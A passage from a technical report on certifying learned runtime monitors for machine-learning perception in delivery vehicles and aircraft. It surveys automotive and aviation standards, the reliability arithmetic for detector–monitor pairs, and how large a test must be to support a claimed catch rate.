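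In this architecture, the safety argument for a component with no assurance of its own depends on the monitor. That is more credit than a monitor can easily get under the automotive standards, but it comes with the strict condition that the monitor be, in He and Schumann's words, "a traditional piece of software certified separately". A learned monitor would also lack assurance, so it could not take that role without an accepted way to certify it.

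Their own design still makes use of learning. They study a neural network that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline, much like the taxiing aircraft in Sharifi and colleagues' experiment. A statistical model learns where the system is safe and where it is not from simulated runs of about three minutes each, concentrating on the boundary. Engineers then write the results as formulas about how signals may change over time, and the onboard monitor checks the signals against them. In TR 5469's terms, the statistical model belongs at usage level B. The monitor can also switch between two neural networks that do well in different conditions before it resorts to the fallback. The formulas can be inspected, but they can only be as good as the simulations behind them.

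F3269 leaves the designer to set the thresholds at which the monitor must switch, as Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) note in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. They also consider the standard's lack of guidance on development assurance levels, the aviation equivalent of ASILs, a major gap. Most applications so far have monitored a controller's outputs, with little work on checking the inputs to a perception model, as an out-of-distribution monitor does.

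### EASA's guidance and the draft ARP6983/ED-324

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for monitors in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Under the objectives that Torens and colleagues quote, an applicant should design the system so that it can monitor whether inputs are within the range and distribution for which the model's performance is guaranteed, whether outputs are within performance limits, and whether the model is confident enough. If the remaining risk is too high, the applicant should add a dedicated layer of protection. EASA anticipates that applicants will do this by disabling the AI component and handing over to a traditional system, with evidence that the protective layers are independent.

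The objectives quoted do not rule out a trained monitor. Such a monitor would presumably be another machine learning component, so the same objectives would apply to it, including the one to monitor its inputs. The guidance covers only AI that assists people or works with them, so it does not cover a fully autonomous aircraft. In November 2025, EASA released its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, for comment.

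SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing a technical standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, that would support such rules. Their slide deck *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before service, and only up to development assurance level C. The levels run from A, for failures that could cause the loss of the aircraft, down to E, for failures with no effect on safety. Developers therefore cannot use the standard for a component that the hazard assessment places at level A or B.

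A small supervised monitor could fit these limits, but a monitor that is the last protection against hitting someone would probably need a higher level. Many out-of-distribution monitors learn what is normal from unlabelled images, which may put them outside a standard for supervised learning even if their task is modest.

The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group expects a separate report in mid-2027 on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

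### The German Aerospace Center's monitor

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built and flew a monitor with EASA's objectives in mind. In their scenario, an air taxi must not land while anyone is standing on the landing site. A neural network marks people in images from a downward-facing camera, and a "safe operation monitor" determines whether the result can be trusted.

The monitor has two parts. One checks the flight conditions against hand-written limits: a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 m/s, a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical, and a position inside a permitted area. The other is learned, in a modest sense: it is the simple kind of out-of-distribution monitor that compares an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training images. To take the four together, it computes the Mahalanobis distance:

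d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new image's four numbers, μ is their average over the training images, and Σ describes how they vary together. The combination can be unusual even if each number is ordinary. For example, an image might be fairly bright but have few edges in a data set where bright images usually have many. If the result is above a cutoff, the monitor rejects the image, and the aircraft has no detection for that moment.

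The team flew a six-rotor drone twelve times over an airfield in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people, and recorded 6,993 images. They labelled a random 587 of these by hand. The table gives the network's performance on all 587 and on those taken within the flight limits.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the flight limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

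The limits exclude many bad images, but six of the twelve flights deliberately broke a limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. With fewer such flights, the improvement would have been smaller. Within the limits, the network still missed 13% of the mannequins, and the check on flight conditions gives no warning of those misses. These figures are for single images. An air taxi could hover and look again, but that would help only if the network did not keep missing the same person.

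To test the image check, the team covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape on the last flight. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure separated the flights completely. It was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. This is good evidence that the monitor could detect a badly blurred lens, but it doesn't show whether the monitor would detect that the network had overlooked a person in a sharp image.

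The prototype was also far from a certified safety function. The team did not connect it to the autopilot or include independent hardware in the test, and they relied on a pilot who could look at the image and take over. They classify the system under EASA's scheme as support for a human decision. The delivery vehicle has no such pilot, so its monitor would have to take on more of the responsibility for safety, with the same kind of evidence to support it.

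### The frameworks compared

The choice of framework affects the delivery vehicle's design. Under ISO/PAS 8800 or TR 5469, the makers can argue that the trained monitor protects pedestrians if they can show that it works and is independent enough of the detector. Under ASTM F3269, they would need a conventional monitor for that purpose, perhaps a braking rule that uses radar. The learned monitor could stay on the unassured side and still request a stop, but the safety argument could not depend on it. This arrangement is close to usage level C in TR 5469 and raises the same question about needless stops.

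Independence comes up in most of the frameworks, but none of the public material specifies how much safety credit a monitor gets for a given degree of independence or a given catch rate.

| Framework | What a monitor may do for the safety argument | If the monitor is a trained model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Lower the ASIL of the part it checks, if the two are independent | The higher grade usually falls on the trained monitor | 2018 edition; third edition in draft |
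| ISO 21448 | Reduce the risk from design shortfalls | Its own triggering conditions need analysis | 2022 edition; marked for revision |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Reduce the risk from AI errors, with an argument that it works | It needs its own requirements, data and verification | Published December 2024; full standard only proposed |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Not covered in public descriptions | Not covered in public descriptions | Published May 2025 |
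| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Trigger a switch to a safe back-up | Possible if independence justifies it; no known route for Class III | Published 2024; successor TS 22440 in draft |
| AMLAS | Help the system tolerate a trained component's errors | It needs a second assurance argument | Published 2021 |
| ASTM F3269 | Carry the argument for an unassured component | It does not fit, because the monitor must be assured | 2021 edition |
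| EASA guidance | Check inputs, outputs and confidence, and add a layer of protection | Presumably the same objectives apply to it | Guidance from 2024; rules proposed in November 2025 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Depends on the system-level safety assessment | Only supervised models with no learning in service, up to level C | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 |

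## How much risk reduction a learned monitor can be credited with

None of the standards fixes the safety credit of a learned monitor, so the makers of the delivery vehicle have to propose a figure and defend it. The traditional answer in safety engineering is that the figure should be close to zero. The reasoning has five steps:

1. If nobody can verify a component, the safety claim rests on whatever checks that component.
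2. The checker therefore has to deserve more trust than the component.
3. In a dangerous system, that much trust requires a design that people can understand and verify.
4. A trained model has no such design.
5. A trained checker therefore earns little credit.

### The case for simple checkers

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the strongest version of this argument in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They begin with the failure rates that dangerous systems have to achieve. Catastrophic failures in an airliner must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would require a similar or lower failure rate.

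Testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about even. A billion hours of testing would take one system about 115,000 years. Engineers make up the difference by examining the design. If they are already 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without a failure can support a prediction of another 10n. A neural network has no design that they can examine in this way, so they cannot justify the longer prediction.

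Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want conventional software to guard the trained parts. This works well for a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, because an ordinary navigation system can check its position and take over. But it works badly for a car, because the guard has to locate pedestrians. If it checks the planned path against the driving software's own model of the road, it cannot protect a pedestrian missing from that model.

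They do give learned monitors a role, modelled on the limitation system in a nuclear power station. That system steps in early to keep the reactor within safe bounds while it continues to run, and a separate shutdown system stops the reactor if that fails. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. In a car, the driving software might take an object for a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A conventional emergency brake would register only an obstruction and stop hard. A learned safety system could change lanes before the brake engaged.

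On this view, the delivery vehicle's monitor would get credit for reducing hard stops but none for preventing collisions with pedestrians. This credit would help support the claim that needless stops do acceptably little harm. The makers would still need a conventional backup to protect the woman at the hedge.

### Objections to each step

The first two steps assume that the whole safety claim depends on the monitor. In the delivery vehicle, only part of it does. The detector already reports 999 pedestrians in 1,000 in time, and the monitor has to catch nine in ten of the rest. Together they miss a tenth as many pedestrians as the detector alone. A monitor that fails one time in ten is less reliable than the detector, but it is sufficient here if it is good at recognising the detector's errors.

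Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept the objection to the third step, which is that a simple checker cannot judge a camera image. They point out that automatic emergency braking deals with forward collisions, whereas one American classification of accidents has 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. These limits of simple checkers are a good reason to want a learned monitor, but they are not evidence that the monitor works.

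One objection to the fourth step is that monitoring is easier than perception, and so easier to assure. The driving software has to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian and predict where each will go, while a monitor could treat both as objects and keep a generous distance from them. Bloomfield and Rushby find it intuitive that such a simple model of the road would be more trustworthy, but they think it is hard to give credible assurance of this.

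How much easier the monitor's task is than the detector's depends on what the monitor looks for. Recognising fog is easier than finding people in it. But to recognise that the detector has missed a woman in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge, the monitor more or less has to find her itself, which the detector has just failed to do.

The most persuasive objection is to the conclusion. The third step is convincing for rates like one failure in a billion hours, but a claim that the monitor misses one detector failure in ten is far more modest. Bloomfield and Rushby call a failure rate of about one in 1,000 "weak" assurance and accept that testing might establish it directly. Such testing is demanding, because the test cases must be a random sample of real operation and somebody must judge every result correctly. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety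 Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) also proposes statistical guarantees for systems with trained components, because existing verification methods do not scale to modern neural networks.

A learned monitor can be credited with some risk reduction on statistical evidence, provided that its miss rate of, say, one in ten was measured on errors the detector actually makes. A miss rate measured on anything else can be wrong by a large factor.

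### Why the two failure rates do not multiply

A "demand" is an occasion on which the vehicle has to react, such as a pedestrian crossing its path. Let x stand for the conditions at the time, p(x) for the chance that the detector makes a dangerous error in those conditions, and m(x) for the chance that the monitor would miss it. If the two fail independently of each other within any one condition, the chance of an undetected error on a random demand is:

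E[p·m] = E[p]·E[m] + Cov(p, m)

E is the average over all conditions, weighted by how often they occur. Cov, the covariance, is positive if p and m tend to be high in the same conditions, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the same formula for a pair of safety systems, taking it from earlier work on programs that separate teams write for the same task.

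The following example is invented, and its figures are separate from the delivery vehicle's tolerances. Fog is present on 1% of demands, and both models perform much worse in it.

| Conditions | Share of demands | Detector errs (p) | Monitor misses the error (m) | Undetected errors per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 0.005 | 0.5 | 25 |
| No fog | 99% | 0.0000505 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
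| All conditions | 100% | about 0.0001 | about 0.01 | about 25 |

On average, the detector makes an error on one demand in 10,000, and the monitor misses about 1% of errors. Multiplying these averages gives one undetected error per million demands. The true rate is about 25 per million, and the covariance between the detector's error rate and the monitor's miss rate accounts for the other 24.

Half of the detector's errors happen in fog, where the monitor misses half of them. It catches nearly all of the others, so overall it catches about 75% and cuts the risk by a factor of four. A team that relied on the monitor's average miss rate of 1% would claim a factor of 100.

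An average miss rate is also a poor guide to which monitor to buy. Suppose a second monitor uses radar and misses 0.5% of errors in fog and 1% otherwise. Its average miss rate is the same as the first monitor's, 0.995%, but it leaves only 0.75 undetected errors per million demands. That is fewer than the detector's average error rate multiplied by the monitor's average miss rate would predict, because the covariance between the two rates is negative: the monitor misses the smallest share of errors in fog, where the detector makes errors most often.

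By the same arithmetic, improving the camera-based monitor in fog reduces undetected errors more than improving it elsewhere. If the developers cut its miss rate outside fog by a factor of ten, its average miss rate falls from about 1% to 0.55%, but the number of undetected errors stays at 25 per million. If they instead cut its miss rate in fog from 50% to 10%, the number falls to about five per million.

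The formula still assumes that the two models fail independently within each condition, and "fog" is a broad condition. The detector's errors in fog may all involve people in grey coats, and the monitor may miss exactly those people. The monitor would then catch none of the detector's errors in fog, leaving 50 undetected errors per million demands, even though every figure for p and m in the table would be unchanged. Splitting fog into finer categories helps, but leaves fewer detector errors in each category for estimating m. Directly counting how many of the detector's errors the monitor catches, as in claim 1.3 of the delivery vehicle's safety case, avoids the independence assumption.

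### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which it is safe to multiply probabilities. One of them had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

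For the simple system, they replace the question of how often it fails with the question of how likely it is to contain any fault. Let pA be the chance that the complex system fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The reasoning is short:

- Both systems must fail for the reactor to stay on when it should shut down.
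- A perfect system never fails, so this can happen only if the simple system is imperfect.
- To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.
- Whether the simple system is imperfect is a fixed fact about it, which doesn't change from one demand to the next. The chance that the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect is therefore pA × pB.

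The chance that both systems fail is at most that product. There is no covariance term because whether a system is perfect does not vary with the conditions. Even a demand difficult enough to make the complex system fail cannot add a fault to a fault-free system.

The assessors do not know pA and pB exactly, and something may defeat both systems at once, such as a mistake in the shared requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such causes, which makes the bound C + (1 − C) × pA × pB. With C at one in 100,000, pA at one in 1,000 and pB at one in 100, the result is about two in 100,000, half of it from the shared causes. Even if better engineering cut pA and pB to one in 10,000 each, the total could not fall below C.

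This bound is poorly suited to a trained monitor. The delivery vehicle's makers expect their monitor to miss one failure in ten, so they already know it is imperfect. pB is therefore 1, the bound is no lower than the detector's own failure rate, and the monitor gets no credit for reducing risk. A better model would hardly change this, since Littlewood and Rushby hold that one failure in testing invalidates a claim of perfection, and Bensalem and colleagues observe that failures of machine learning models are "too easy to find". *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" system, but a monitor with a known miss rate of 10% is far from quasi-perfect too.

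A further difficulty is that a monitor can do exactly what its designers specified while checking a property that is a poor sign of the fault it is meant to find. Littlewood and Rushby explain how this happened in 1997 on an Airbus A300 during a series of stalls. An onboard monitor was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as physically implausible, and so as evidence that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays for a while as they were trying to recover it.

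They conclude that a monitor can be perfect only in checking its stated property. How well that property matches the real event varies between situations, so the match has a reliability, like any other fallible component. A learned monitor's whole decision rule is a match of this kind, between patterns in an image and errors of the detector, so there is no separately stated property that it could check perfectly.

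Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a one-in-1,000 probability of imperfection is enough for a monitor to reduce missed failures usefully. For false alarms they suggest one in a million, unless a false alarm does little harm or testing shows that false alarms would be rare anyway. The false-alarm figure is stricter because a false alarm can happen at any time, whereas a missed alarm matters only when the monitored component has failed. The stricter figure applies to the delivery vehicle because it brakes hard on every alarm, and its developer cannot meet that figure by claiming that the monitor is perfect.

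A monitor that earns zero credit under this method can still be useful. In the fog example, it catches three errors in four. The bound applies only to checkers with no known failures, so the team must instead measure how the detector and the monitor fail together.

### When the monitored component improves

That measurement holds only for the detector the team tested. In the fog example, suppose more training removes all the detector's errors outside fog and changes nothing else. The detector now makes half as many errors, but the vehicle is hardly any safer, because the monitor was already catching nearly all the errors that the training removed. The monitor's catch rate drops from 75% to 50% even though the monitor is unchanged. If the same training also raises the error rate in fog from 0.005 to 0.006, the detector still makes 40% fewer errors than before, yet undetected errors rise from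 25 to 30 per million.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found this effect in a driving simulator. Five versions of a neural network, saved at successive stages of training, drove a car through a town. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, was a hand-written program that detected obstacles with a laser scanner and applied the brakes. Combining 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations gave 2,400 scenarios.

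Each version of the driver first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the drive with the monitor running and let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. This showed whether the monitor would have prevented that crash. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which was the last.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
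|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the fifth version crashed less often than the second without the monitor but more often with it. The difference was largest with twice the vehicles, when the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes without the monitor and 18% more with it. The fifth version had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could deal with, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent.

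If a team had measured the monitor with the second version and reused that figure for the fifth, it would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four levels. The actual average was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

The numbers do not carry over to real vehicles. The car in the experiment crashed every few kilometres, which is far too unsafe for any road, and errors may shift differently in a mature system. Terrosi and colleagues also excluded crashes caused by the monitor's own braking, and they offer the result only as proof that the effect exists. The monitor did make every version of the driver safer than it was alone. But one example of the effect is enough to refute the common argument that improving a component without changing its monitor must make the vehicle safer. They conclude that engineers have to assess the component and the monitor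 together after every change to the component.

The monitor in this experiment was hand-written, so simplicity does not prevent the effect. Retraining a learned monitor on the new detector's errors does not make the old measurements valid again, because both models have then changed.

### Ways to gain independence

Developers can try to reduce the covariance by using different sensors, training data, teams or methods for the monitor than for the detector. Each of these differences removes some shared causes of failure and leaves others.

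Giving the monitor a different sensor probably helps most. The York monitor for speed-limit signs took the same inputs as the component it checked, so anything that hid a sign from the camera affected both. Low sun would not affect a radar-based monitor. But two sensors on the same vehicle cover the street from nearly the same place, so neither can detect a child behind a parked van. The vehicle also has to combine their signals. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and a laser scanner. According to the timeline that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept switching between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown" as it gave priority to first one sensor and then another, so it never determined where she was going.

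Training the monitor on different data from the detector can compensate for a gap in one data set, for example if the detector's images all come from summer and the monitor's include winter. It does not help with situations missing from both. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included the pedestrian whom another car threw into a robotaxi's path. They also think developers will keep encountering such difficult cases as they collect more data.

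Using separate teams can guard against one team's mistakes. Littlewood and Rushby review experiments with ordinary software in which teams wrote programs for the same task without contact with each other. The programs could not be assumed to fail independently, since some inputs are hard for everybody. The benefit can still be large, and Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus had apparently had no critical failure in flight controls that used diverse software. But nobody knows how to predict the benefit for a particular system.

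Teams also share any mistakes in the requirements they are given. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled the movement of fuel between tanks could not send its commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The makers of the delivery vehicle could easily make the same mistake, for instance by ignoring the monitor whenever the detector reports high confidence that the road is clear.

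Changing the method, for example by pairing a neural network with a hand-written rule or another type of network, can remove weaknesses that come from one way of learning. But no method can find a person in a camera image if fog has hidden her completely.

These measures make it more plausible that the monitor will catch the detector's errors, but none quantifies the risk reduction. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm that failures are independent at the level that strong claims need, though they say engineers can establish modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is absent. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, therefore advise developers not to assume independence and to use experimental data on how failures coincide wherever they can. *Conservative bounds for the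 pfd* describes another option, assessing the pair as a single system. This method starts from a cautious estimate of how often two diverse programs fail together and revises it after the system has handled a number of demands without failing.

### Writing the credit into the safety case

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, has published a template for the part of a safety case that deals with a monitor. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote it for the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence. The template divides the argument into three claims, about the trained sensor, the "guards" that check it, and the recovery action after an alarm. A side claim has to justify why these three together make the system safe enough. Bloomfield and colleagues stress that the structure is unremarkable and that the difficult reasoning belongs in the side claim.

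An example elsewhere in their report shows why. Two object detectors on different cameras each find 85% of vehicles, and the resulting claim is that both miss a vehicle with a probability of 2%. That figure is 15% of 15%, which assumes that the detectors' misses are independent. The supporting evidence is supposed to include an analysis showing this independence, and a footnote advises using a worst-case figure if possible. If glare blinded both cameras on one demand in ten and their other misses were independent, each detector could still find 85% of vehicles overall, but both would miss the same vehicle about 10% of the time.

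For the invented fog example, the template might produce these claims:

| Part of the template | Claim | A doubt the team must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The detector makes a dangerous error on at most one demand in 10,000 | The test streets had less fog than the delivery area |
| Guard | The monitor misses at most half of the detector's errors in fog and one in 200 otherwise | The tests included too few detector errors in fog |
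| Recovery | Every alarm stops the vehicle in time | In fog, the alarm comes too late |
| Side claim | At most 26 errors per million demands go undetected | Fog becomes more frequent, or the detector changes |

The side claim contains the safety credit, a reduction from 100 undetected errors per million demands to about 25. It also has to include how common fog is, because if fog rises from 1% to 3% of demands in November, undetected errors triple to about 75 per million, even with both models unchanged. The credit therefore applies to a particular detector, monitor and place of operation, and the team cannot transfer it to another town without checking the weather there.

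Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards. They give the traditional argument that guards need more assurance than the sensor and that a trained guard might be impossible to verify. However, their list of possible doubts includes a trained guard that nobody can fully verify, and one remedy they offer is to argue from reliability instead of correctness. If a guard resembles the sensor too closely, they suggest different input data, a separate computer, or an estimate that allows for some dependence. The claims in the table are also about reliability. They cover how often the monitor fails and under which conditions, but not whether its design is correct.

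The credit must also subtract the harm that the monitor does. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines a monitor's "safety gain" as the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without it, which ranges from −1 to 1 on the paper's scale. The gain could be negative on the quiet streets of the earlier example, where needless stops caused more collisions than the monitor prevented. The 75 errors per million demands that the monitor catches in the fog example are therefore an upper limit on its benefit.

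The team can get a much better result by dividing the work between a simple checker and the learned monitor. Suppose they exclude fog from the ODD and add a visibility sensor with a hand-written rule that stops deliveries when fog appears. If the rule always worked, only the errors outside fog would remain, and the monitor misses 0.25 of those per million demands. If the rule failed to detect fog on one foggy demand in 100, and those demands were no worse than other foggy ones, this would add another 0.25. The total would be about 0.5 per million, compared with 25 when the vehicle drives in fog and relies on the monitor. Engineers can inspect the rule and test the sensor by conventional methods, and the safety claim for the learned monitor then covers only the conditions in which it performs well.

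## Testing whether a monitor catches dangerous errors

The safety credit for the delivery vehicle's monitor depends mainly on what share of the detector's dangerous errors it catches. An alarm should count as a catch only if the vehicle then stops in time. A test that counted every alarm would have recorded a success in a simulated encounter from *AutoAgent0* (2026) that ended in collisions. Animals crossed the road and a rule-based monitor sent a braking request, but the driving software gave its original plan a higher score and kept going, then braked too late to avoid hitting them.

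### Unusual inputs and dangerous errors

Researchers often test a monitor by mixing ordinary images with unusual ones and counting how many of the unusual ones it flags. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a monitor with a perfect score on such a test, one that flags every unusual image and no ordinary one. They then compared its alarms with the errors of image classifiers on 27 mixed data sets. When the unusual images showed objects for which the classifier had no category, the perfect monitor missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It missed more when the unusual images were ordinary ones with added blur, extra brightness or deliberate manipulation.

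Even the 7% makes the monitor look better than it is. A classifier is always wrong about an object for which it has no category, so images of such objects add many errors that the monitor catches by definition. The monitor never raises an alarm on ordinary images, so it misses every error there, such as the missed woman at the hedge.

The usual test, which measures how well a monitor spots unusual images, can also favour the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, and the one that clearly caught the most errors did not stand out on that test.

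Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, found a similar gap for missed people. They trained a monitor on photographs labelled by whether a detector had missed anyone. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and rejects a photograph if the two disagree. The researchers compared it with three out-of-distribution monitors, setting each monitor to reject about 5% of the photographs in which the detector had missed nobody. In the photographs that their monitor accepted, the detector had found 84.5% of the people. With the out-of-distribution monitors, the figure was between 65.1% and 65.5%, barely above the 64.3% that the detector found across all the test photographs.

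The comparison is uneven because only the new monitor was trained on labelled failures. A simpler classifier with the same labels and features reached 83.7%, so most of the gain probably comes from the labels and features rather than the way of comparing them. The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in photographs that the best monitor accepted.

### Safety gained, hazard left and availability lost

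A catch rate says nothing about the cost of the alarms. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, by the same four researchers as the 2022 study of unusual inputs, therefore adds two measures to the safety gain. All three are averages over the situations in the ODD:

- Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual hazard = safety with a perfect component − safety with the monitor
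- Availability cost = mission performance without the monitor − mission performance with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard the component creates without the monitor. If every error is equally harmful, each measure is a fraction of the images tested. Suppose the detector errs on 20 images in 1,000, and the monitor flags 15 of those 20 and 30 of the other 980. The safety gain is 0.015, the residual hazard 0.005 and the availability cost 0.030.

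The result depends heavily on what the tester counts as harm. In the paper's driving simulation, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its detector places a person in a danger zone ahead. The monitor stops the car if the image loses contrast or if the detector's bounding boxes appear implausibly. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise, and scored each run in two ways.

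| What the researchers scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time in whole runs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors but prevented only about four of the eight accidents. The loss of availability jumped because an alarm ended the run, so one early alarm removed all the driving that would have followed. A real vehicle could set off again, so the 80% figure overstates the loss. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so the test probably overstates how many accidents the monitor would prevent.

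### Three kinds of monitor on approach to a runway

Dario and colleagues used these measures to compare monitors of operating conditions (ODD), unfamiliar inputs (OOD) and the model's own behaviour (OMS). The monitored model is a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Using different runways avoids the overlap between training and test images that probably helped the York sign monitor. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, partly because its box had to match the runway closely to count as correct.

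The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits. The OOD monitor used simple image statistics such as brightness, and the OMS monitor used the detector's internal features. The last two columns of the table are derived from the published figures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
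| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that raised alarms at random would reject equal shares of wrong and correct outputs. The ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors, and only the OMS monitor was clearly better. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but random alarms on the same number of images would have caught about 41%.

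The ODD monitor may still be worth having because it is meant to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the safety case covers, whether or not the detector is about to fail. But it should get little credit for catching the detector's errors. Dario and colleagues themselves consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

### A 93.5% catch rate in simulation

*Taming Silent Failures* reports a much better figure for FAME, its method of generating monitors from formal rules. The test rule required the detector to give a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 simulated drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times without any internal sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%) and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives.

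*Taming Silent Failures* counts as a failure any breach of the rule that the monitor was built to check. This includes a case in which a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the confidence score dropped for three images, even though the detector never lost the pedestrian completely. The monitor missed two failures, and in both the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor caught a case in which the detector lost a pedestrian in glare, but only because the detector had detected that person earlier.

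The 93.5% is therefore good evidence that the monitor catches unstable detections, but weak evidence that it catches cases where the detector misses a person from the start. The sample is also small. Even if the 31 failures were typical, the monitor's two misses are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as high as 19%.

### How many errors a test needs

If a monitor misses a share p of errors, the chance that it catches n independent errors in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the team needs a test that a monitor with p = 1% would pass at most 5% of the time:

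0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The test therefore takes 299 errors, all of them caught. A single miss raises the number to 473.

| Claim about the miss rate | Errors needed with no misses | Errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

The delivery vehicle's monitor is allowed to miss one in ten dangerous errors, so a test with 29 errors could be enough if the monitor catches them all. But a monitor that misses 5%, well within that limit, would catch all 29 only 23% of the time. The team should plan for a larger test that allows some misses.

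The errors must also be independent, and successive images of the same person are not. If 299 error images show only ten people, and the monitor either catches or misses each person throughout, a perfect score rules out only miss rates above 26%. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) has the same problem. It tested a monitor on real laser-scanner data, but its 918 error frames come from just 150 scenes of 20 seconds each. Some test sets are too small even if their cases are independent. *Drive the Thoughts* had only nine unsafe driving plans in its main test set, and some versions of its monitors flagged six of them. With so few cases, the true catch rate of those versions could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

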